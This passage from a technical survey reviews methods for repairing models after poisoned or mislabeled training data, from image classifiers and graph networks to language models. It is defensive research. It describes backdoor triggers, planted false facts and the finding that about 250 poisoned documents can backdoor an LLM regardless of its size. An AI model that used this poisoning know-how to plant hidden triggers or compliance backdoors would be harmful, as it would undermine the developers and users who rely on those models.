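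All three datasets have ten classes, and Imagenette has the largest images. The confusion test was also milder than the one Goel and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10. If the 1,000 swapped labels were spread evenly over both classes, 90% of the labels in those classes were still correct, compared with half in the earlier test, and ordinary training would mostly learn to tell the classes apart anyway. It is unknown whether REM can heal a model in the harder version.

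REM used β = 1, a stopping point of 20%, and the same masks throughout. This is a strength, because several competing methods needed different settings for different faults. But Schoepf and colleagues advise a stopping point above random chance, which is 50% with two classes, so 20% is too low for data like the tissue images in PCam. They took the other methods' settings from earlier papers. They ran SCRUB with several settings, and the notes to the SVHN and Imagenette tables suggest that they kept the best one for each condition, judged by the true labels. That would favor SCRUB, since a developer does not have the true labels.

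REM still led with masks a quarter of the size, scoring 76.4 on CIFAR-10 and 69.3 on SVHN. These runs are hard to compare with the main ones because Potion's CIFAR-10 score rose to 67.7. Potion does not use masks for its repair, so something else about the models must have changed as well.

On CIFAR-10, REM took 10.7% of the original training time, compared with 14.0% for SCRUB, 9.1% for Potion, and 0.2% for NPO. REM must also keep the enlarged network in memory during the repair. Doubling the channels in every layer can roughly quadruple the parameters, because each channel connects to every channel in the previous layer. The paper gives no memory figures. REM also needs the whole training set, unlike the CUTS method of Mozafari and colleagues.

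Schoepf and colleagues consider the masks the weakest part of REM. They compared REM with an ideal version that gives the shared mask to every bad image, including the undiscovered ones, and REM performed almost as well. Masks that overlap more for similar images might narrow the gap.

### Whether the fault can return

Schoepf and colleagues did not test what happens if a developer continues training the repaired model, but a study that two of them worked on gives cause for concern. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used a range of unlearning methods to remove individual training examples from image classifiers. Accuracy on the removed examples was about 50% after unlearning, but further training on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100%. The same training left accuracy at 50% in a model retrained from scratch. *Source-Free Class Relearning*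 (2026) describes a similar rebound for whole classes, with little change in accuracy on other classes.

REM deletes the new neurons, but its step 2 changes the original ones much as other unlearning methods do, so traces of the fault could survive in them. Further training on the original training set could restore the fault more directly, because the set still contains the 450 undiscovered triggered images and no reserved neurons remain after step 4 to absorb them. A useful test would be to continue training one copy of the repaired model on clean images and another on the original training set, and measure the trigger's effect on both after every epoch.

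## Repair guided by data believed to be clean

A developer who cannot find all the bad data may still be able to tell which data is probably right. Scaled activation projection (SAP) repairs an image classifier using a small set of training examples that appear to be correctly labeled, and needs no forget set. Cognac repairs models trained on networks, such as papers linked by citations, by moving the model's representations of damaged items closer to those of their clean neighbours. RELOAD, by Newatia and colleagues, uses the retain set and a saved gradient after the developer has deleted the forget set.

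### Scaled activation projection

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, its input activations, and multiplies them by a matrix of weights W. Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, start from the idea that a network which has memorized wrong labels produces spurious activations to accommodate them. SAP estimates which directions the activations of correctly labeled examples take, and weakens the network's response to all other directions. It has five steps:

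1. Compute the model's loss on the training examples and take the 1,000 with the lowest loss as the trusted set.
2. Run the trusted examples through the network. For each layer, write the input activations as the columns of a matrix R. In a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over the image, every patch under the filter gives one column.
3. Factor R by singular value decomposition, R = UΣV<sup>T</sup>. The columns u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, … of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the diagonal of Σ holds a singular value σ<sub>i</sub> for each. The share of the trusted activations that lies along u<sub>i</sub> is s<sub>i</sub> = σ<sub>i</sub>² / (σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + …).
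4. Turn each share into a scaling factor, λ<sub>i</sub> = c · s<sub>i</sub> / ((c − 1) · s<sub>i</sub> + 1), where c is a positive number that the developer chooses.
5. Put these factors on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, build the projection P = UΛU<sup>T</sup>, and replace W with WP.

Multiplying W by P has the same effect as passing every incoming activation through P first. The network stays the same size, and the repair takes a single update.

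The factor λ<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of direction u<sub>i</sub> that SAP keeps. If c is 1, this fraction equals the direction's share. As c grows, all the factors approach 1 and the repair changes less. A direction loses half its strength when its share is 1/(c + 1). Kodge and colleagues found that c = 30,000 consistently worked well for artificial noise. At that value, SAP strongly weakens only directions that hold less than about 1/30,000 of the trusted activations.

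### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with weights W = (2, −1), and that two trusted photos give the activations (3, 3) and (0.3, −0.3). Then

R = [3, 0.3; 3, −0.3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The decomposition gives u<sub>1</sub> = (1, 1)/√2 with σ<sub>1</sub>² = 18, and u<sub>2</sub> = (1, −1)/√2 with σ<sub>2</sub>² = 0.18. The shares are 0.990 and 0.0099. With c = 10, the scaling factors are 0.999 and 0.091, and the projection is

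P = [0.545, 0.454; 0.454, 0.545]

The new weights WP are about (0.64, 0.36). The output for the trusted photo at (3, 3) remains 3.00. A mislabeled photo with the activation (3, 1) had an output of 5, of which 2 came from the trusted direction and 3 from the other one. The projection reduces this output to 2.27, which removes most of the untrusted part.

If the mislabeled photo in the example is wrongly counted as a third trusted photo, the second direction's share rises to 0.054 and its factor to 0.36. The photo's output then falls only from 5 to 3.80.

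### Results on label noise

Kodge and colleagues added errors to 10% or 25% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained two kinds of image network. They used symmetric noise, asymmetric noise with a different random error rate for each pair of classes, and "hierarchical" noise that confuses only similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They gave the other methods small sets of examples known to be correctly or wrongly labeled: 5,000 correct for fine-tuning, 1,000 correct and 200 wrong for SCRUB, and 5,000 correct and 1,000 wrong for selective synaptic dampening.

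The table gives test accuracy. The first three columns are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25% noise, and the averages cover all eight conditions on each dataset.

| | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Hierarchical | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-100 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 79.5% | 79.8% | 86.4% | 84.6% | 61.5% |
| Dampening | 79.5% | 80.4% | 86.4% | 84.7% | 61.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.2% | 82.8% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 62.2% |
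| SCRUB | 83.8% | 83.6% | 88.0% | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| SAP | 85.5% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 63.2% |
| Retraining without the errors | 92.5% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 70.3% |

SAP had the best average on both datasets without any verified labels; even the validation set used to choose c contained noise. But on average it recovered only about 40% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100. The other methods were also tightly restricted. Fine-tuning nearly matched retraining on asymmetric noise when Santana and Cordeiro gave it the whole retain set, with every error known. SAP is therefore most useful to a developer who has no list of errors.

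SAP works with low-loss examples, but competing methods did significantly worse when Kodge and colleagues gave them such examples as a retain set. This is probably because the model already fits these examples, so they produce almost no gradient to train on, whereas SAP uses only their activations. SAP also needs less tuning, with 16 trials compared with about 675 for SCRUB.

SAP also improved models that had been trained with methods designed to tolerate label noise. On CIFAR-10 with 25% symmetric noise, it added between 3.1 and 4.0 points to three of them. The fourth, MentorMix, was already at 89.6%, and SAP added 0.9. On real label noise, the gains were smaller but consistent:

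- 63.8% to 64.7% on Mini-WebVision, a set of labeled web images
- 67.5% to 69.6% on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs, with a ResNet-50
- 69.1% to 71.4% on Clothing1M with a vision transformer.

Using more than 1,000 trusted examples brought no significant further gain.

### Faults that spread through a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. In a network with n layers, a bad node can therefore affect nodes up to n edges away.

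Suppose physics papers have the feature 1 and biology papers −1, and each layer averages a paper's value with those of its neighbours. A physics paper with two physics neighbours averages to 1. If an attacker adds two fake citations to biology papers, the average falls to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. In the next layer, a physics neighbour with no fake citations averages this 0.2 with two values of 1 and gets 0.73. This neighbour has correct features, a correct label and only genuine edges, so a search for bad data would not flag it.

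In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied two attacks on graph data, both aimed at a pair of classes. One adds fake edges between nodes of the two classes, and the other swaps labels between them, as in interclass confusion. Their method, Cognac, alternates between repairing the affected nodes and unlearning the wrong labels.

To find the affected nodes, Cognac inverts the features of the known bad nodes, replacing each value x with 1 − x, and runs the network on both the original and the inverted features. It treats the k% of nodes whose outputs change most as affected. If the manipulation consists of fake edges, Cognac uses the nodes at both ends of each known fake edge as the known bad nodes.

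Cognac then adjusts the network's internal representation of each affected node v, a list of numbers z<sub>v</sub>. Let p be a neighbour of v outside the known bad set and n a known bad node. The loss is

−log σ(z<sub>v</sub> · z<sub>p</sub>) − log σ(−z<sub>v</sub> · z<sub>n</sub>)

where σ here is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term pulls v toward its neighbour, and the second pushes it away from the bad node. If the two inner products are 0.5 and 2, the pull has a strength of 0.38 and the push 0.88. Once they reach 3 and −3, both strengths are about 0.05, so the loss acts mostly on nodes that are still too close to the bad data.

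The other half of Cognac alternates gradient ascent on the known bad nodes' labels with ordinary training on the remaining nodes. Each has its own optimizer and step size, and a smaller step for the ascent usually works better. This half suits the label attack well, but in the edge attack, the nodes at the ends of a fake edge have correct labels. The ascent therefore pushes the model away from correct answers, and the ordinary training has to make up for this.

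### Cognac's results

Kolipaka and colleagues used ten graphs of citations, co-authorships and products bought together. The smallest has 2,120 nodes and the largest, OGB-arXiv, has 169,343 nodes and over a million edges. They varied the identified fraction α from 5% to 100% and compared the repairs with an "oracle" trained on the whole unmanipulated graph.

Five earlier methods, four of them designed for graphs, mostly failed to restore accuracy on the attacked classes even at α = 1. GNNDelete, which adds a trained deletion step after each layer, did reasonably well in some settings but lowered accuracy on the other classes by up to 10.9 points. UtU only cuts the fake edges when the model makes predictions. This stops messages from passing along those edges, but the weights still reflect what the network learned from them. SCRUB and MEGU keep the model's predictions on the remaining data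 close to the old ones, and Kolipaka and colleagues suspect that this preserves the errors of affected neighbours and undiscovered bad nodes. Plain fine-tuning on the remaining data did better than these methods and matched retraining in some tests.

Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy when 5% of the bad data was identified. It often beat retraining, by more than 10% on OGB-arXiv, and the paper reports that it is eight times more efficient. The next table shows what each half of the method contributes on Coauthor CS, a co-authorship graph, and Cora, a small citation graph.

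| | CS, attacked classes | CS, other classes | Cora, attacked classes | Cora, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 44.3% | 89.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Repair of affected nodes only | 47.2% | 89.8% | 42.1% | 60.5% |
| Ascent and ordinary training only | 67.2% | 86.6% | 59.9% | 61.3% |
| Cognac | 79.3% | 82.3% | 75.5% | 56.6% |
| Oracle | 90.1% | 90.0% | 71.1% | 60.7% |

Moving the affected nodes uses no labels, so it does little or nothing alone, but it adds 12 to 16 points to what the other half of the method achieves.

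The repair lowers performance on the other classes, by 7.5 points on Coauthor CS and 4.0 on Cora in this comparison. On Cora, Cognac beats the oracle on the attacked classes and loses to it by about as much on the rest. The repaired model may simply predict the two attacked classes more often. Averaged over the identified fractions, the loss on the other classes was smaller on Coauthor CS (1.4 points for fake edges and 0.4 for swapped labels) and similar on Cora (4.5 and 2.9).

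### Repair without the forget set

Newatia and colleagues designed RELOAD for privacy deletion, so that a company can erase a person's records immediately instead of keeping them until the next round of unlearning. A developer repairing a model could also use it if someone has already deleted the data from a compromised source. The method's steps are under "Retraining when only part of the bad data is known".

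The ten-label example shows how RELOAD recovers the gradient of deleted data. At θ = 0.5, the saved gradient over all ten labels is 0 because training ended at a minimum. The nine remaining labels have a combined gradient of −0.5. Subtracting this from the saved gradient gives 0.5, the gradient of the deleted wrong zero. One ascent step of size 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55, close to the 0.556 that retraining gives. When the saved gradient is zero, this step is the same as an ordinary training step on the retain set, so most of RELOAD's effect must come from resetting parameters and training again.

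RELOAD resets the parameters with the smallest relative gradient on the forget set, which is almost the opposite of how dampening selects parameters. A small gradient can mean that a parameter fits the forget set well, as the method assumes, but it can also mean that the parameter is unrelated to the forget set, in which case resetting it destroys something useful.

In the corrective tests, Newatia and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1 for triggers and interclass confusion, using three attack sizes. They report that RELOAD had the highest corrected accuracy in most experiments and that its advantage was clearest at low α. It took 14% to 40% as long as retraining. Its weakness is retained accuracy. The next table shows the change in retained accuracy from the unrepaired model for the middle-sized attacks, averaged over all values of α. In the last row, the developer has corrected the identified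 examples and returned them to the training data.

| | CIFAR-10, trigger | CIFAR-100, trigger | CIFAR-10, confusion | CIFAR-100, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +1.3 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| RELOAD | −8.1 | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.2 |
| RELOAD with corrected examples | −7.9 | −73.2 | −0.0 | −22.3 |

With triggers, the loss hardly depended on α. Its standard deviation across the ten values of α was about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. This fits the design, because RELOAD resets a fixed share of the parameters, 40% for the CIFAR-10 trigger, however few bad examples the developer has found. The loss also suggests that the final training did not fully rebuild the network, which could be one reason the network did not relearn the trigger from the remaining triggered images.

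Corrected examples left the model at 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 triggers, the same as guessing, even though they should make the task easier. Newatia and colleagues used the same settings for both versions, and settings tuned for one may have failed on the other. The loss from RELOAD is also uncertain. With 100 triggered CIFAR-10 images, the standard method lost 7.8 points in the main results but 2.8 in a separate comparison of variants.

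### When the trusted data is contaminated

SAP assumes that the lowest-loss examples are correctly labeled. This assumption is reasonable for random label errors, which a network learns late and with difficulty. It is doubtful for triggered images, because a network can fit 500 of them with one simple rule, and many could end up among the 1,000 lowest losses. SAP would then treat the trigger's direction as trusted and preserve it. Consistent labeling mistakes carry the same risk. Kodge and colleagues did find smaller gains for hierarchical noise than for other kinds on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100.

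A trusted set of 1,000 examples is enough even for a large dataset, so people can check it. Checking would catch wrong labels and visible triggers, but not correctly labeled poisons with faint pixel changes. Kodge and colleagues mention using human experts to pick the examples but consider it tedious or impractical for large datasets.

The neighbours that Cognac pulls representations toward can include undetected bad nodes. At α = 0.05, 95% of the bad nodes are undetected. The good results at that fraction suggest that the repair still works as long as most neighbours are clean. An attacker could break that condition by concentrating the bad nodes in one part of the graph.

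The method also assumes homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to be linked. In a payment network where fraudulent accounts deal mostly with honest customers, pulling an account toward its neighbours would make fraud harder to recognize. Kolipaka and colleagues tested mainly homophilic graphs and left other graphs to future work.

RELOAD treats the whole retain set as clean in its final training, so it is as exposed to undiscovered bad data as fine-tuning is. It also relies on the saved gradient matching the current parameters. If the developer has trained the model further since saving the gradient, they have to recompute it over all the data, which is impossible once the forget set is gone.

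## Language models: restoring what false training text displaced

A mislabeled cat photo has one wrong label, and a developer can test a repair by checking whether the classifier now outputs "cat". A language model's training text has no such label. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token in its training text is a training target. If some of that text falsely describes Aaron Burr, an American politician, as a small business owner, the tokens in that claim are targets, as are those in any true sentence beside it.

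The same claim can also appear in many wordings. One document may state Burr's occupation outright, while an article about Saudi Arabia mentions his business in passing, so a developer who finds the first may miss the second. Checking the repair is also harder, because "lawyer" and "politician" are both correct answers and the model may decline to answer. A refusal removes the false claim without giving users the true one, so it counts as removal but not healing. The GPT-2 experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues largely avoided these problems because the model only had to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

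### Planting false facts in RESTOR

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning can restore knowledge that false text has displaced. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 people from the database Wikidata and replaced some of the values with plausible wrong ones. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. Each false fact appeared about 60 times, which implies roughly 250 altered facts.

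In some versions the passages also contained true facts about unrelated things, such as the architect of the Sydney Opera House, with up to five true facts for every false one. The researchers continued training Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on these passages. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

To test the model, they asked it for one property of one person, after giving it five example questions and answers about other people. They sampled three answers, and GPT-3.5 compared each with the values in Wikidata. The model passed if most of its answers were acceptable. In a manual check of 100 verdicts, GPT-3.5 was right 94% of the time.

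The original model answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. Training on the false facts alone lowered this only to 61.5%, but adding unrelated facts (k = 5) lowered it to 44.5%. The unrelated facts made the passages longer and more varied, which may have helped the model learn the false ones. They also made the passages harder to detect by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Average perplexity fell from 30.0 to 15.8.

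When asked for Burr's occupation, the original model answered "politician" and the corrupted model answered "musician". A sample passage in the paper calls Burr a small business owner, so the corrupted model did not just repeat that passage. It also called Nelson Mandela a musician. Burr and Mandela appear in the paper's worked examples but not on its list of 50 people. The false training text seems to have damaged the model's knowledge of occupations in general. In a separate test that supports this reading, the researchers planted false facts about 25 people, and accuracy fell from 66.3% to 48.7% for those people and from 65.0% to 50.3% for 25 others whom the false text never mentioned.

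### Which methods restored the facts

Rezaei and colleagues gave each unlearning method all the corrupted passages, so the identified fraction α was 1. The retain set was general web text with no correct information about the people concerned. They compared three methods:

- gradient ascent
- KL, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the corrupted model, much as SCRUB does
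- negative preference optimization (NPO), the variant of gradient ascent whose push fades as the model forgets.

They tuned the settings on 100 of the facts, using the correct answers.

The table shows the results for k = 4. The middle three columns cover questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model did not. For Burr's occupation, "politician" or another correct answer would count as "recovered", and "musician" would count as "unchanged". The last column covers questions that both models had answered correctly.

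| | Accuracy, all questions | Recovered | New wrong answer | Unchanged | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model | 45.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% |
| KL | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |

Gradient ascent and KL mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. NPO brought accuracy to within 2.4 points of the original model's and did about as well at every other value of k. For Burr's occupation, the model repaired with NPO gave "lawyer", which is correct but differs from the original model's answer.

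The overall accuracy somewhat overstates how many individual facts returned. At least 4.5 of NPO's 63.4 points must come from questions the original model got wrong, given the recovered and lost shares. Some of these points may reflect chance differences between sampled answers or errors by the judge. For example, the judge rejected the answer "writer" for Mandela from the model trained with gradient ascent, although the accepted answers included "autobiographer" and "screenwriter".

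The result also depends on the model and the passages. On Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 35.0%, and NPO brought it back only to 42.5%. With passages written from a different set of instructions, gradient ascent and KL restored part of the knowledge, so these methods do not always only forget. At k = 4, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 53.3% with gradient ascent, 57.0% with KL and 62.1% with NPO.

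### Why the true answer can come back

Rezaei and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the original model's answers, the corrupted model's answers, and other plausible values. Negative preference optimization (NPO) and gradient ascent both lowered the probability of the corrupted answers. NPO shifted that probability back to the original answers, whereas gradient ascent spread it over the other plausible ones. NPO had no access to the correct facts, so the corrupted model must still have contained them.

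Part of the reason may be that, as with a classifier, pushing down "musician" brings back "politician" only if "politician" is still the strongest alternative. This fits another finding in *RESTOR*, that the model usually recovered properties it had originally predicted well, such as citizenship and languages spoken, but rarely recovered causes of death or awards, which it had predicted poorly.

This does not explain why gradient ascent did worse than NPO. Two likely causes are that its updates don't weaken as the model unlearns a passage, and that it lowers the probability of every token, including those in the true sentence about the opera house. When Rezaei and colleagues supplied passages that contained only the false facts, accuracy at k = 4 rose from 42.0% to 57.7% for KL and from 35.3% to 47.5% for gradient ascent, while NPO's fell slightly to 60.5%. A developer using KL or gradient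 ascent would therefore do better to isolate the false statements first. Rezaei and colleagues say the causes of success and failure still need more analysis.

In one test, no unlearning method restored the model's accuracy. The researchers took encyclopedia passages and replaced common names with those of five target people, so that one passage credits the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau with Beyoncé's albums. Accuracy on these people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and after unlearning it was between 28.4% and 32.4%. The passages contradict the truth about each person in hundreds of unrelated ways, so the model may not have retained the correct answers strongly enough for unlearning to restore them.

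### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers often save checkpoints, copies of a model's parameters at different stages of training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the false text. They fine-tune this checkpoint, θ<sub>0</sub>, on the forget set to get θ<sub>1</sub>, and then subtract the change from the final model:

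θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − c · (θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>)

where c sets the strength of the repair. CUTS, the method of Mozafari and colleagues, also subtracts a change in the parameters, but it measures that change on the finished model. A finished model has already learned that Burr is a small business owner, so training it on the claim again may reveal little about what the claim first changed.

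The table shows accuracy on the RESTOR questions. For Llama, the "earlier" checkpoint is the base model before instruction training, and for OLMo it is one trained on about an eighth of the pretraining text.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the false text | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| Corrupted model | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| NPO | 48.5% | 34.7% |
| Change measured on the finished model | 44.5% | 38.5% |
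| Earlier checkpoint | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| Checkpoint just before the false text | 64.0% | 47.8% |

The last row uses a checkpoint from just before the model was trained on the false text. This is the uncorrupted model, so a developer who had it could simply go back to it. Earlier checkpoints are a fairer test, and using them still recovered 74% of the lost accuracy for Llama and 66% for OLMo. But if the false text had been scattered through the whole pretraining corpus, only a very early checkpoint would predate it.

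NPO worked well in *RESTOR*, but in the follow-up it recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy on this Llama model and none on OLMo. The follow-up uses different models and a different implementation of NPO, and it does not explain why the results differ. NPO's success in *RESTOR* therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work on other models.

The follow-up also compared forgetting with recovery on TOFU, the questions about invented authors. RMU, a method that often makes the model refuse such questions, removed the true answer in 86% of cases on Llama. The resulting model gave the same answer as a model never trained on those authors in only 12% of cases, compared with 45% to 46% for the checkpoint method. On the RESTOR questions, Llama scored 41.5% after RMU, slightly worse than the corrupted model.

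### How many poisoned documents are enough

The RESTOR experiments assume that the developer has found all the false text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about what a partial search misses. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered among the clean ones, that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 72 models.

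The attack aims to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers counted it as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

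The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests on data that included poisoned examples teaching it to comply after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work.

Souly and colleagues did not test a partial clean-up, so the estimates here are inferred from their results. Removing some of the poisoned documents and retraining from scratch should be equivalent to repeating their experiment with fewer of these documents. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, and nobody tested the numbers in between. The table shows what share of the poisoned documents a developer would have to find to get below 250 and down to 100.

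| Poisoned documents planted | Share found when 250 are left | Share found when 100 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 60% |
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 98% |

An attacker can therefore offset a better search by planting more documents, and the developer cannot dilute those the search misses by adding clean text. Reducing 250 planted documents to 100 through a random audit would require inspecting 60% of the corpus.

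The inference is weaker for a developer who continues training the existing model. In a smaller experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining attacks did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. However, they cite work by Hubinger and others in which triggers planted in larger models at a later stage did survive it. The threshold of 250 documents was measured for a simple behaviour, and a false fact about Burr may need more or fewer.

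### Repair from a few known examples

There is very little evidence on correcting large language models from an incomplete forget set. The repair experiments described here use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and artificial faults, and none tests a method that is given only some of the documents containing a false fact. *RESTOR* uses only about 3,000 passages and describes this as a first step toward realistic cases.

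In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) tested a small forget set, but for removing the effect of a trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 instruction-answer pairs, 799 of which combined a trigger phrase with an irrelevant answer in the style of science fiction. The repair used about 40 of those 799 pairs (α = 0.05) and about 120 clean examples, and it changed only LoRA parameters.

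RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the 40 bad examples with ordinary training on the clean ones, weighting each example by its estimated influence. A bad example gets more weight if it strongly affects the other bad examples and less if it affects the clean ones. The next table shows how often the model still gave the planted kind of answer, for trigger phrases used in training and for held-out variants. The table also gives perplexity on clean text, where lower is better.

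| | Training triggers | Held-out triggers | Perplexity on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Training on the 120 clean examples only | 86.0% | 47.2% | 54.6 |
| Ascent and clean training, equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retraining without any of the 799 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

With only ten known examples, RapidUn still reduced the rates to 24% and 15%. As with image triggers, a few examples were enough to weaken a fault that all the bad examples shared. The clean examples contained no undiscovered poison, which probably helped. The retraining reference was trained without any of the 799 poisoned examples, so the experiment does not show how well retraining would work at α = 0.05.

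RapidUn was much less effective on a larger dataset of about 57,000 instructions. It reduced the success rate on training triggers by 29.0 percentage points, while retraining reduced it by 96.7. RapidUn took 8 minutes and retraining took 10 hours, but RapidUn did not repair the model. The poisoned model's success rate must have been at least 96.7%, so the trigger still worked at least two thirds of the time after RapidUn. Zhao and colleagues measured whether the planted answer disappeared, but not whether a correct one replaced it.

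*Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, the defense for summarization models, also unlearns whatever examples its detector finds. Running gradient ascent on about 1,000 of them takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. For ordinary forgetting, *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines forget sets that omit some of what a model has memorized or include things it never learned.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) proposes a way to repair a model whose triggers nobody has identified. The developer plants several triggers of their own, all with the same fixed response, and trains the model to represent them similarly. The model tends to represent the unknown triggers that way too, so they start producing the same response. The developer then fine-tunes the model on triggered inputs paired with correct answers, which aims to restore correct behaviour as well as remove the planted response.
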